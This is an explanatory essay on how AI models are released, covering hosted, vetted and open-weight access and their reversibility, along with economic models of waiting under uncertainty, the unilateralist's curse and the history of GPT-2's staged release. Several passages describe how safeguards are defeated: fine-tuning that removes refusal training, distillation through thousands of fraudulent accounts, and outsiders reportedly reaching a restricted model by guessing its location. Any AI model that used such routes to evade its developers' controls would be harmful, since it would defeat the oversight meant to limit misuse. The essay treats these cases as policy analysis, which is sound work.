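# Releasing powerful AI: how public and expert views have changed, and how access is decided when capabilities are new

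## Forms of release and which of them can be undone

A developer releases an AI model when it lets people outside the organisation use it. Anyone can type a question into ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI, but users do not get a copy of the model behind it. Meta has put the files of its Llama models on the internet for people to download and keep. Other models go only to a short list of approved organisations, and some stay inside the company that built them.

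Tests before release reveal only some of what a model can do. Users discover more over the following months, including uses the developer would have wanted to prevent. How much the developer can then do about those uses depends on the form of release it chose.

### Model weights and what a copy of them allows

A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT is, for practical purposes, a very long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. The weights determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, and training adjusts them until the outputs are useful. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says the weights "capture what the model has learned". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them, which fill about 810 gigabytes of memory. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report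 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts. Copying the trained weights costs almost nothing by comparison, which is why so much of the argument about release concerns them.

Most people use models through hosted access, where the model runs on the developer's servers and the user sends text over the internet and gets text back. A person with a copy of the weights can do several things a hosted user cannot. They can run the model on their own machines, so that sensitive data never leaves the premises, and keep the same version for as long as they like. Researchers can study its internal computations. Anyone with the skill can fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples they choose, to draft legal documents or to work in a language the developer neglected.

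They can also remove the safeguards that stop or detect harmful use. Some safeguards, such as filters, monitoring and account checks, run on the developer's servers, so a downloaded copy comes without them. Others, such as a model's trained habit of refusing dangerous requests, are part of the weights, and further training can undo them. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which ordinary users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for a harmless purpose.

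Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argued that a developer cannot release enough of a model for good uses while holding back what harmful uses need, because a file of weights is "how to" information and the same information serves both. Shevlane's example was DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but users who found a substitute online had full use of it.

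Shevlane's alternative is structured access, in which a developer lets people use a model through a controlled interface without giving them the model itself. This is possible because a model is a tool as well as a piece of information, and a developer can share the tool while keeping the information. Structured access requires controls on who may use the model and for what. It also requires controls on modification and copying, since a user who can alter or rebuild the model can get around the controls on use.

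"Open weights" here means the release of a model's parameters for anyone to download, run and modify. Most downloadable models are only open-weight, though people often call them "open source". Their developers publish the parameters but withhold the training data and code, and sometimes the licence forbids certain uses.

### From internal use to fully open release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) provides the most common classification of release options. It sorts systems announced between 2018 and 2022 into six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based, downloadable and fully open. More open release makes a system easier for outsiders to study and audit, but gives the developer less control over the risks. Staged release describes a process over time more than a fixed level of access. Solaiman treats gating, which means admitting only selected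 people, as a separate choice that a developer can add to hosted, cloud-based or downloadable access. Hosted access provides a chat window, while cloud-based access provides a connection for the customer's own software. They differ mainly in convenience, so "hosted access" covers both from here on.

**Internal use.** Solaiman's examples of closed systems were Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher. The developer keeps every option, including opening the model later. Outsiders learn only what the developer chooses to show them, which may be just its best results.

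**Vetted access.** The model stays on servers that the developer controls, and only people or organisations that have passed a check may use it. The developer can therefore offer abilities that it would not offer to the public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one underlying model in two forms: Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general users, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer, for a small number of partners in cyber defence. The developer can watch what approved users do and can revoke their access. Some people still get in without passing the check, since users share passwords and screens. Outsiders also reportedly got into an Anthropic model by guessing its location (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*).

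Vetting works much less well for downloads, because once an approved researcher has the file, the developer cannot reliably stop them from sharing it. Özcan and colleagues still recommend verified downloads for some advanced models, following the example of medical databases such as UK Biobank. They also recommend closed test environments, where researchers can work on a model without holding its weights.

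**General hosted access** lets anyone who accepts the terms sign up, and the developer sees the traffic. The developer can limit how many requests a user makes, filter them, close accounts, and withdraw a single ability or the whole model. It can also change the rules as it learns. OpenAI allowed some uses of GPT-3, its 2020 language model, outright (such as extracting keywords from a passage), banned others (such as spam), and decided some case by case (such as writing social media posts). A fix on the server reaches every user at once. The developer can also switch a model off and bring it back, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the summer of 2026 after an order from the US government. Suspending a model does not take back the answers users have already received.

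In a **staged release**, the developer widens access in steps and leaves time between them to study the effects, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. The developer can reverse its decision only until the weights are out, which may happen early. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before the planned release of the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later. Solaiman estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years, so a developer can learn little in 12 days.

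**Open weights.** A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer restrict access, monitor use or roll the release back, according to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. This account is somewhat more credible because the Chinese company Z.AI, which publishes its own models' weights, helped write it. They also observe that a developer can always open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where developers publish models and code, can take a model down, which deters casual users, but a determined person will find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. Licences help little. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's terms prohibited.

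Most precautions therefore have to come before release. One is to remove dangerous material from the training data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this can be ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences that developers add after training, though the model may also lose some useful abilities.

Not everyone can afford to run a model that is available to everyone. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that running Llama 3.1 405B on one's own premises took at least $200,000 worth of specialised chips, and DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model, about $256,000 worth. These early-2025 prices overstate the barrier, because people can rent the machines by the hour or use a smaller version of the model. Tse and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the misuse risk from the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced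 actors. The same costs keep many academic researchers from benefiting from these models.

In a **fully open release**, the developer publishes the training data, code and documentation along with the weights. EleutherAI, a decentralised research collective, did this with its GPT-J model. Others can then check how the model was made and, with enough computing power, rebuild it with changes. Publishing these extra materials makes little difference to control over the model itself, since the weights are already public.

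| Form | What the developer can still do | Main benefits | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Everything | Time to test; no outside misuse | Nothing to undo |
| Vetted access | Monitor, add safeguards, remove a user, withdraw the model | Strong abilities reach selected users; outside testing | Yes, apart from leaks and past outputs |
| General hosted access | The same, with far more users to watch | Wide use at low cost to the user; repairs reach everyone | Yes, apart from past outputs and copying through them |
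| Staged release | Pause or stop before the next step | Evidence from each step informs the next | Until the weights go out |
| Open weights | Publish a new version; ask sites to remove copies; enforce a licence in court | Research, privacy, adaptation, a stable version, less dependence on a few firms | No |
| Fully open release | The same as for open weights | All of these, plus the means to check and rebuild the model | No |

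### Copying, theft and the cost of withdrawal

The "yes" in the last column needs qualifying, because a competitor can copy some of a hosted model's capabilities through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation is a standard technique that companies also use to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns in which three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it. In September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory on distillation and wrote that Moonshot had used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

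Anthropic competes with these firms, and a count of exchanges measures how much text left its servers, not how much ability the new models gained. Still, switching off the original model does not affect a model that has already learned from it, and the new model is unlikely to have the original's safeguards.

Theft would be worse, because the thief would get the weights themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers.

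A second difficulty is that withdrawing a service hurts people who have come to depend on it. OpenAI removed its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5, restored it after users protested, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from the protest on the social network X. These users valued the relationship and habits they had built with the model over long use, and many doubted that the newer one was an adequate replacement. Users quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) had learned the model's quirks and built working routines around them, and paying customers objected to losing their choice of tools.

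Wu found the posts by searching for the protesters' own hashtag, so they show why some people minded the withdrawal but not how many did. They also show that even when a developer is able to reverse a release, doing so gets harder as more users come to depend on the model. OpenAI had listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance, compared with GPT-4o, among the improvements in GPT-5. In the company's view, then, some of the attachment that made the old model hard to withdraw was a reason to move people off it. A developer can't take an open-weight model away from someone who has downloaded it, so the permanence that worries safety researchers also assures that user of continued access.

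### Who decides, and how sure they must be

The developer usually decides how a model is released. Governments can restrict a release or require tests beforehand, and hosting platforms decide which models and modified copies they will carry. Critics of restricted access object that it concentrates power in a few rich companies, which then decide who may use the technology and for what. Shevlane accepted the worry but doubted that open release would resolve it, because people who download a model can use it freely but gain no say over how others use it. If the aim is shared control, Shevlane argued, governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access and hold developers to them. This would address the rules of use but do less for a laboratory or small country that wants to build on a model without asking permission. Tse and colleagues count the ability to do so among the main benefits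 of open weights.

Whoever decides on a release must judge whether it is safe, which depends on what the model can do, who will have it and how well the safeguards hold. They must also decide how sure to be before going ahead. Two advisers might agree that a new model has a one-in-twenty chance of giving serious help to criminals and still disagree about releasing it, because one is thinking of hosted access, where the developer could correct much of the mistake, and the other is thinking of open weights. For this reason, Tse and colleagues want the warning levels in pre-release tests set lower for open-weight models than for hosted ones. Caution deprives researchers, small firms and patients of a model they would have used in the meantime, but a developer that keeps a model closed this year can still open it next year, when it knows more.

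## Before 2019: theories of deciding before the consequences are known

Long before there were powerful language models to release, economists and philosophers studied the value of keeping a choice open, and when doing so has no value. They wrote about wild land, auctions, weapons secrets and faulty software, and many of the arguments about AI releases since 2019 have precedents in that work.

### Collingridge's dilemma

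David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can avoid a technology's bad effects only if they know what the effects are and can still change the technology, and that these two conditions rarely hold at the same time. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive.

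Part of the reason is social. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on the dilemma, describes how people and institutions adapt to a new technology, until groups with an interest in keeping it obstruct any attempt to control it. Users of GPT-4o, for example, fought its withdrawal. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives the example of schools, which may be unable to stop using language models even if they turn out to harm learning.

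With a hosted model, this loss of control takes months or years. A developer that publishes weights gives up most of its control on the first day, when it knows least about what the model can do.

Since nobody forecasts the effects of a new technology well, Collingridge favoured decisions that people could correct once they knew more. That is a reason to prefer hosting a model to releasing its weights. A developer cannot work out from this alone how much present benefit to give up to keep its decision correctable, but economists had a way to calculate it.

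### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered an area of wilderness that a planner could develop now or later. Development is permanent, and nobody yet knows how valuable the wild land is. A planner who compares expected costs and benefits today, and ignores the chance of learning more, will develop too readily, because new information can change the decision only while the land is undeveloped.

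Preservation therefore has an extra value, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year. The "quasi" distinguishes it from an older idea of option value that depended on people's dislike of risk. Arrow and Fisher's planner would take any bet with a positive average payoff, but still has a reason to wait. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises on economic policy, lists uncertainty, an irreversible step and an opportunity to learn as the conditions for this value to exist. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, relates it to the theory of business investment, in which a firm can have the same reason to postpone building a factory that looks profitable today.

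An example with invented numbers applies this to a model release. In each of two periods, a developer can open a model's weights or host it, but an open release can't be reversed. Open release brings society a benefit of 10 per period, and hosting brings 2. The model has a 0.15 probability of being dangerous, in which case it does 50 of damage in each period that it is open and none while it is hosted.

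| Choice | Total if the model is safe (85%) | Total if it is dangerous (15%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open now | 20 | −80 | 5 |
| Host in both periods | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Host first, learn the truth, then choose | 12 | 4 | 10.8 |

A developer that considered only the first two rows would open the model, since 5 is more than 4. Hosting for one period and then deciding is worth 10.8, more than twice as much. If the developer hosted first but learned nothing, its best choice would still be to open in the second period, for an expected total of 4.5. The difference of 6.3 comes from learning and is the quasi-option value.

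The table also shows that in the 85 cases out of 100 where the model was safe all along, its would-be users lost 8 because of the delay. These losses are easy to overlook because people who never had a tool seldom know what it would have done for them. The 10.8 already includes them, however, and waiting is still better on these figures. But if the chance of danger were 5% instead of 15%, opening now would be worth 15 and waiting only 11.6, even if the developer were certain to learn the truth. The two choices are equally good when the chance of danger is about 9%.

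Real tests do not reveal the whole truth. Suppose the test catches a dangerous model with probability *s* and never raises a false alarm. A safe model then goes on to open release, a dangerous model that the test catches stays hosted, and a dangerous model that it misses does its damage in the second period. The expected value of waiting is:

2 + (0.85 × 10) + (0.15 × *s* × 2) + (0.15 × (1 − *s*) × (10 − 50)) = 4.5 + 6.3*s*

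Waiting is better than opening now once *s* exceeds about 0.08, so even a test that misses nine in ten dangerous models would justify the delay. The threshold is this low because a period of waiting loses only 0.5 on average here, while a dangerous release causes a large loss. False alarms would raise the threshold. A test that wrongly flagged one in ten safe models would reduce the value of waiting by another 0.68.

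Now suppose that a rival will open an equally capable model in the second period, whatever this developer does. The world will then get the benefits and the damage of an open model in that period. Hosting first is worth 2 + 2.5, or 4.5, so opening now is better by 0.5. If the rival releases only with probability *r*, hosting first is worth 4.5 + 6.3*s*(1 − *r*). With a perfect test, hosting first remains better until the rival's release is about 92% likely. Hosting first is therefore better only if the developer learns something by waiting and others do not release first.

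The second condition can be self-fulfilling. If two developers each expect the other to open, both have a reason to open now, for an expected total of 5, although both would prefer the 10.8 they could get by waiting together. A developer that wants to release also has a motive to overestimate *r*.

### Learning from use and gradual adoption

In the example, the developer learns what it needs to know from hosting. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had assumed something similar, since in their model information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. Knowledge about AI does not always arrive that way. Gans (2024), an economist, argues that some harms, such as whether AI will replace workers, are hard to assess without real use in the market. According to the summary in Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial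 intelligence*, slowing down makes little sense for such harms, provided that society can withdraw the technology or repair the damage afterwards.

If only open use could reveal the danger, the developer would learn nothing from hosting first, which would be worth 4.5, less than opening now. If the developer could also take an open model back, the best plan would be to open it, watch, and withdraw it if it proved dangerous, for an expected 11.3. But developers cannot withdraw published weights. Gans's argument is therefore a good one for wide hosted access but a much weaker one for open weights, unless the harm is slow or mild enough to repair.

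Caution can also discourage people from making useful things. Gans cites Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

Acemoglu and Lensman applied Arrow and Fisher's reasoning to a technology that spreads through a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have many harmful uses, a disaster that would leave some of the sectors that had switched unable to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people grow more confident that none is coming. A sector should switch when the extra output it would gain now exceeds the expected loss from a disaster, including the loss from being unable to switch back. The best path of adoption is gradual, usually slow at first and faster later.

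In an illustrative example, the initial chance that the technology will lead to a disaster is 20%, and if a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. The estimated risk falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

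In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly because the damage it can do grows with its abilities. Rapid growth also means that a short delay gives up a smaller share of everything the technology will eventually produce. The result depends on large damages; where the damage is smaller than the output, faster improvement calls for faster adoption. The 40- and 60-year figures also rest on the assumption that people learn about the danger at the same speed however many sectors have adopted the technology, which Gans disputes. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that people might learn from early use, and that this could justify trials in a few sectors.

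In this model, private firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is a tax on use, set separately for each sector. Another is to let firms in less dangerous sectors decide for themselves when to adopt, and make those in the most dangerous sectors wait until the risk has fallen.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model a developer that can learn from a limited release. The developer is also more optimistic about the risk than the regulator and considers only the harm it would bear itself. In this model, the regulator should allow immediate release to everyone if the expected harm is low enough. Otherwise, the developer should first test the system on a limited group of users.

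A tax equal to the harm done would produce the right behaviour if the developer and the regulator agreed about the risk. But an optimistic developer expects a small bill and releases too soon. The regulator could tax expected harm and correct for the optimism, but it would need to know what the developer believes, and the developer would gain by pretending to be more worried than it is. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should decide directly, in two stages. It would first permit release or require a test, and after the test it would approve the system or have it withdrawn.

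They prove that this policy is the best available, judged by the regulator's own beliefs. A regulator that greatly exaggerates the danger would follow the same policy and keep useful systems from the public. The policy also requires a first stage that the developer can undo, so the developer could start by giving a thousand people hosted access, but not the weights.

### The unilateralist's curse

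In the two-period example, a single rival can defeat a policy of waiting. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed that this danger grows with the number of people able to act, even if they all mean well. One of their examples is the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb. Four governments are thought to have known it by the late 1970s, and all had kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy did more harm than good.

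The reasoning comes from auctions. Bidders estimate an object's value differently, and the one with the highest estimate wins, so the winner often pays too much. Similarly, when any member of a group can release something, the member who judges release most favourably decides whether it is released.

Suppose that a release would be harmful, and each of *N* developers has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least one releases is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For ten developers who are each wrong one time in ten, this is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

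Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They can do this without talking to one another if each considers what being the only one in favour would imply. In one version of their model, someone who is the only person able to act should go ahead whenever the estimated benefit is above zero. If four people could act, each should go ahead only when their estimate exceeds one standard deviation, the typical size of an error.

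Another method is to vote and accept the result. If ten developers with independent errors needed a majority of six to release, they would approve the harmful release about once in 7,000 cases. Scientists did something similar in 1974, when American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They kept to the agreement until a conference at Asilomar settled on guidelines in February 1975. National laws can solve the problem within a country but not between countries, because the government with the most favourable view of a technology is the one most likely to allow it.

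Developers' errors are rarely independent, because AI companies read the same papers, run similar tests and hire one another's staff. The 65% figure assumes independent errors. If all ten developers always made the same mistake together, the harmful release would happen 10% of the time, so the true figure lies somewhere between 10% and 65%. Shared errors also make voting a weaker remedy, because a vote among ten developers with the same blind spot is no safer than the judgement of one.

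Letting any worried party stop a release would replace a bias toward release with a bias against it. If all ten parties must agree, and each wrongly judges a good release harmful one time in ten, they will block it 65% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues include this case and give the veto in the United Nations Security Council as an example.

A more general objection is that people who act alone have done a lot of good. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most of the others with access to them would presumably have voted against it. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that in the past the curse may have offset an excessive respect for authority. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, defends the view in its title and observes that people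 tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else. Neither side has a proper count of good and bad cases. Irreversibility does not distinguish the good cases from the bad, since Ellsberg could not have taken the papers back either.

### Bostrom on openness

In 2017, Bostrom asked in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* whether more open development of AI would be good for the world. The paper is mainly about the prompt publication of source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. It predates today's debate over open weights, but much of that debate covers the same arguments.

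Bostrom favoured almost any increase in openness in the near term. Code and ideas cost little to share, and wider use spreads the benefits. Delay could do serious harm, because about 1.2 million people were dying on the world's roads each year and better automated driving might eventually prevent most of those deaths. Bostrom listed military uses and social control among the concerns, but expected the benefits to outweigh them.

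The long-term assessment was much less favourable, because it concerned AI far more capable than people. If everyone has the same algorithms, the leading developers will be closer in capability. Suppose the leader needs six more months to make its system controllable. It can take that time if it is far ahead, but in a close race it would be overtaken by a less careful developer. The more competitors there are, the more likely one of them is to proceed without adequate safeguards. The same applies to any safety measure that makes a system slower or less capable.

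The opposing fear was monopoly. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had argued that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". Bostrom agreed that openness would make it harder for one small group to keep the benefits, but doubted that a large number of AI systems would keep each other in check, because systems built from the same published code might share the same flaw. In some fields attack may also be much easier than defence, and a world with many independent actors would then be in constant danger from the worst of them.

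Bostrom also distinguished between kinds of openness that people tend to discuss together. He thought sharing safety techniques was clearly good, and that openness about a developer's goals and plans was generally good too. Outsiders could be particularly useful in safety work, because developers can fool themselves more easily about whether a system is safe than about whether it performs well. A developer can be open in these ways without publishing everything. Shevlane's later proposal for structured access depends on a similar distinction.

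A developer might try to get the benefits of both openness and secrecy by starting open and closing later, when the stakes are higher. Bostrom thought this possible, but if a developer can stop sharing whenever it likes, its present openness doesn't guarantee that it will share the most valuable systems. He saw this as a drawback, because the ability to reverse course is useful to a cautious developer but makes its promises less credible.

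### Deadlines for software flaws

A delay that starts as a precaution can last longer than it needs to. A company has little reason to finish the studies that would justify opening a hosted model if it earns money from the model while rivals and researchers can't build on it. People in computer security dealt with a similar problem by setting a time limit.

When researchers find a flaw in a company's software and publish it immediately, attackers can use it before a fix exists. If the researchers tell only the company and wait, the company may be slow to fix it, since its customers suffer much of the damage. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled a public body that sets a protected period before disclosure and a software company that decides when to release its fix. In their model, the best period is long enough for the company to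 write the fix but short enough to keep it under pressure to do so. The industry's usual period became 90 days, sometimes with 30 more.

The method depends on three conditions, according to Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), whose paper *The Oracle's Gambit* extends the reasoning to AI models that defenders receive before the public. Attackers must not already know the flaw, the company must be able to repair it before someone else finds it, and users must have time to install the repair before attackers use it to work out what the flaw was. In a later model, *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, releasing an update is itself a disclosure, and disclosing can be the best policy only when attackers could easily find unknown flaws anyway. The benefits are also hard to measure. Landolt and colleagues cite research by Rescorla that found no clear statistical evidence that finding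 and disclosing flaws makes software much better.

A deadline for releasing an AI model would similarly limit how long a developer could withhold it without giving reasons. But the 90 days normally end with a repair, while a developer's waiting period may end with a model that is still dangerous and no known way to make it safe. The developer would therefore have to give a decision and the evidence for it by the deadline, but not necessarily release the model.

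## 2019 to 2022: GPT-2's staged release and the move to hosted access

In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 and declined to publish it. AI researchers normally shared the models they trained, and OpenAI had a strong record of doing so. Over the next nine months, the company released GPT-2 in four steps and watched what happened after each. Arrow and Fisher had recommended delaying permanent changes to wilderness while there was something to learn, and the staged release was an early attempt to do the same with a language model.

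### Four models in nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on text from 8 million web pages to predict the next word. The model could continue almost any opening for a page or more, though it sometimes changed the subject abruptly or described fires burning under water. On familiar topics such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the abuses the company feared, including misleading news stories, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam. The company withheld the weights, the training data and the training code. It called the decision an experiment, said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months.

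The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, which was large for 2019, though Meta's later Llama 3.1 405B has 270 times as many. OpenAI had also trained three smaller versions, which wrote less coherently, and it published the weights of all four from smallest to largest.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Fear of misuse, and doubt about its own decision |
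| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model this capable |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

OpenAI could not withdraw a version once it was released, so the smaller versions served as a trial for the largest. If spammers had started using the 355-million-parameter version, OpenAI might have found out before releasing the largest one. But a small model may write too badly to be worth abusing, and in that case the absence of abuse is a poor guide to what people will do with a better model.

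OpenAI gave selected outside researchers the larger versions of GPT-2 before releasing them to the public. Four institutions studied how readily people believed GPT-2's text, how extremists might use the model, what biases it had, and whether software could recognise its output. For researchers without access to the models, OpenAI published about 250,000 text samples from each version.

### What the studies measured

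Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain showed people news articles written with GPT-2. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, 72% of one group judged them credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had chosen which of the model's articles to show, as a propagandist would, so the result applies to GPT-2 combined with human selection. OpenAI wrote that such findings made it more cautious.

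By November the Cornell team had asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions of GPT-2 out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*. OpenAI treated the small gap between the last two as a reason to publish the full model. This was reasonable because the 774-million version was already public and OpenAI could not recall it, but OpenAI had chosen to release that version three months earlier. The full model scored 0.84 higher than the 355-million version, more than four times the gap between the last two versions, so comparing each release only with the previous one can hide a large total change.

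Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested whether extremists could use GPT-2 to produce propaganda. They fine-tuned copies of the model on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and the copies produced propaganda for each ideology. The experiment showed that this misuse was possible, but not whether real extremists, who had always had enough people willing to write propaganda, would want the help.

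Detecting GPT-2's output was harder than OpenAI had hoped. Its own detector caught about 95% of the text written by the full model, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone. If 1,000 of every 100,000 posts on a website were machine-written, a detector that was right 95% of the time about both kinds would flag 950 of them, along with 4,950 posts written by people. About five in six flagged posts would therefore be false positives. At 99.9% accuracy, it would flag 999 machine-written posts and only 99 written by people. OpenAI thought a working system would need accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%, and expected detection to become more difficult as models grew. It published the detector anyway, while acknowledging that this would help people who wanted to evade it.

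OpenAI also looked for signs of misuse, including on internet forums. It found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. It added that it could not know of every threat, and that a determined group could build its own copy without waiting for a release.

### Why little misuse proved little

The November report left open whether the fear had been groundless. Its result could have come from a harmless model, a dangerous model released slowly enough for people to prepare, or misuse that nobody noticed.

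The lack of clear misuse by November 2019 was weak evidence that GPT-2 was harmless, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose an observer in February 2019 thought it equally likely that GPT-2 was harmless and that it was dangerous enough to need a delay. Suppose also that the chance of seeing no clear misuse by November was 95% if the model was harmless. If it was dangerous, the chance was still 75%, because the delay might prevent misuse or misuse might go undetected. By November, the observer should raise the probability that the model was harmless from 50% to only about 56%.

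The period after November 2019 was a better test of how dangerous GPT-2 was, because anyone could use the full model. No large campaign built on it has come to light, probably because GPT-2 was never very dangerous. Better defences are an unlikely explanation, since OpenAI's own detector was not good enough to rely on.

This evidence does not settle whether OpenAI was right to wait, because OpenAI did not have it when it had to choose in February. As in the earlier two-period example, waiting can be the better choice even for a model that is probably safe, provided that the developer learns from the delay. OpenAI did learn something about how readily people believe generated text and how well it can be detected. It learned much less about its original worry, which was how much damage a supply of cheap, plausible text would do.

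### The critics of 2019

Many academics thought OpenAI was seeking publicity. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, summarised their complaints the day after the announcement. They thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was being secretive to make it seem special. The press had encouraged this view, as OpenAI briefed selected journalists in advance and many stories then appeared about an AI too dangerous to release. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* proposed "OpenAI improves machine learning model for text generator" as a more accurate headline.

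Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, agreed that the method was not new but thought the academics had missed the point, since every layperson he had spoken to was amazed by the results. He estimated that another organisation could train an equivalent model in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. He therefore thought withholding the model would give a couple of months to prepare, much as security researchers give notice of a software flaw. He thought it would do little to stop a foreign government, which could easily find $100,000 for a disinformation campaign, but would deny the model to small organisations, including some that might have built defences. Howard did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

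In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, argued that OpenAI should release the full GPT-2 model. Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Knowing about Photoshop protects people from doctored photographs, while knowing about the atom bomb protects no one from it. Stalin could erase his enemies from pictures because few people knew that pictures could be altered. Zhang therefore held that the best defence against a deceptive technology is to make its power widely known.

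This argument is stronger for a single forged article than for many. A reader who knows that machines can write reviews still cannot tell which of 500 reviews to trust, and may doubt the honest ones. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, published in reply, objected that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never depended so much on social media for the truth. Zhang accepted that a short delay might be sensible for some models, but asked OpenAI to commit to a release date. OpenAI had only set a date for reviewing its decision.

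### One copy withheld and another published

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Germany, announced that he had replicated the full GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July. He had used computers that Google lent to researchers for free, plus 600 to 800 euros of his own money. The training took about a week, according to his technical account, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*.

This put him in the position that Bostrom and colleagues had described in their paper on the unilateralist's curse. Leahy published his reasons at length and asked people to change his mind. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes his account of what happened next. Staff at OpenAI talked with him for an hour, and he found them respectful but was still inclined to publish. He changed his mind after a conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned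 with the dangers of advanced AI. He still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2, but an argument about later models persuaded him. Someone would eventually build something truly dangerous, he wrote, and "there need to be commonly accepted safety norms before that happens". If researchers punished each other for delay, they would race to publish first.

Leahy's copy was also a poor one. Researchers often measure a language model by its perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts real text better. On one standard test, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and the copy 109.47, according to the *Addendum* to Leahy's essays. He doubted that the copy was as dangerous as even the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in February. Commenters on LessWrong called his decision not to publish it symbolic, and one suggested that it had spared him some embarrassment. Leahy thought the copy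 might still save others some computing time, and that publishing it would undercut his message. He gave up little by withholding it, so the episode is weak evidence that a norm of restraint could hold when a model was valuable.

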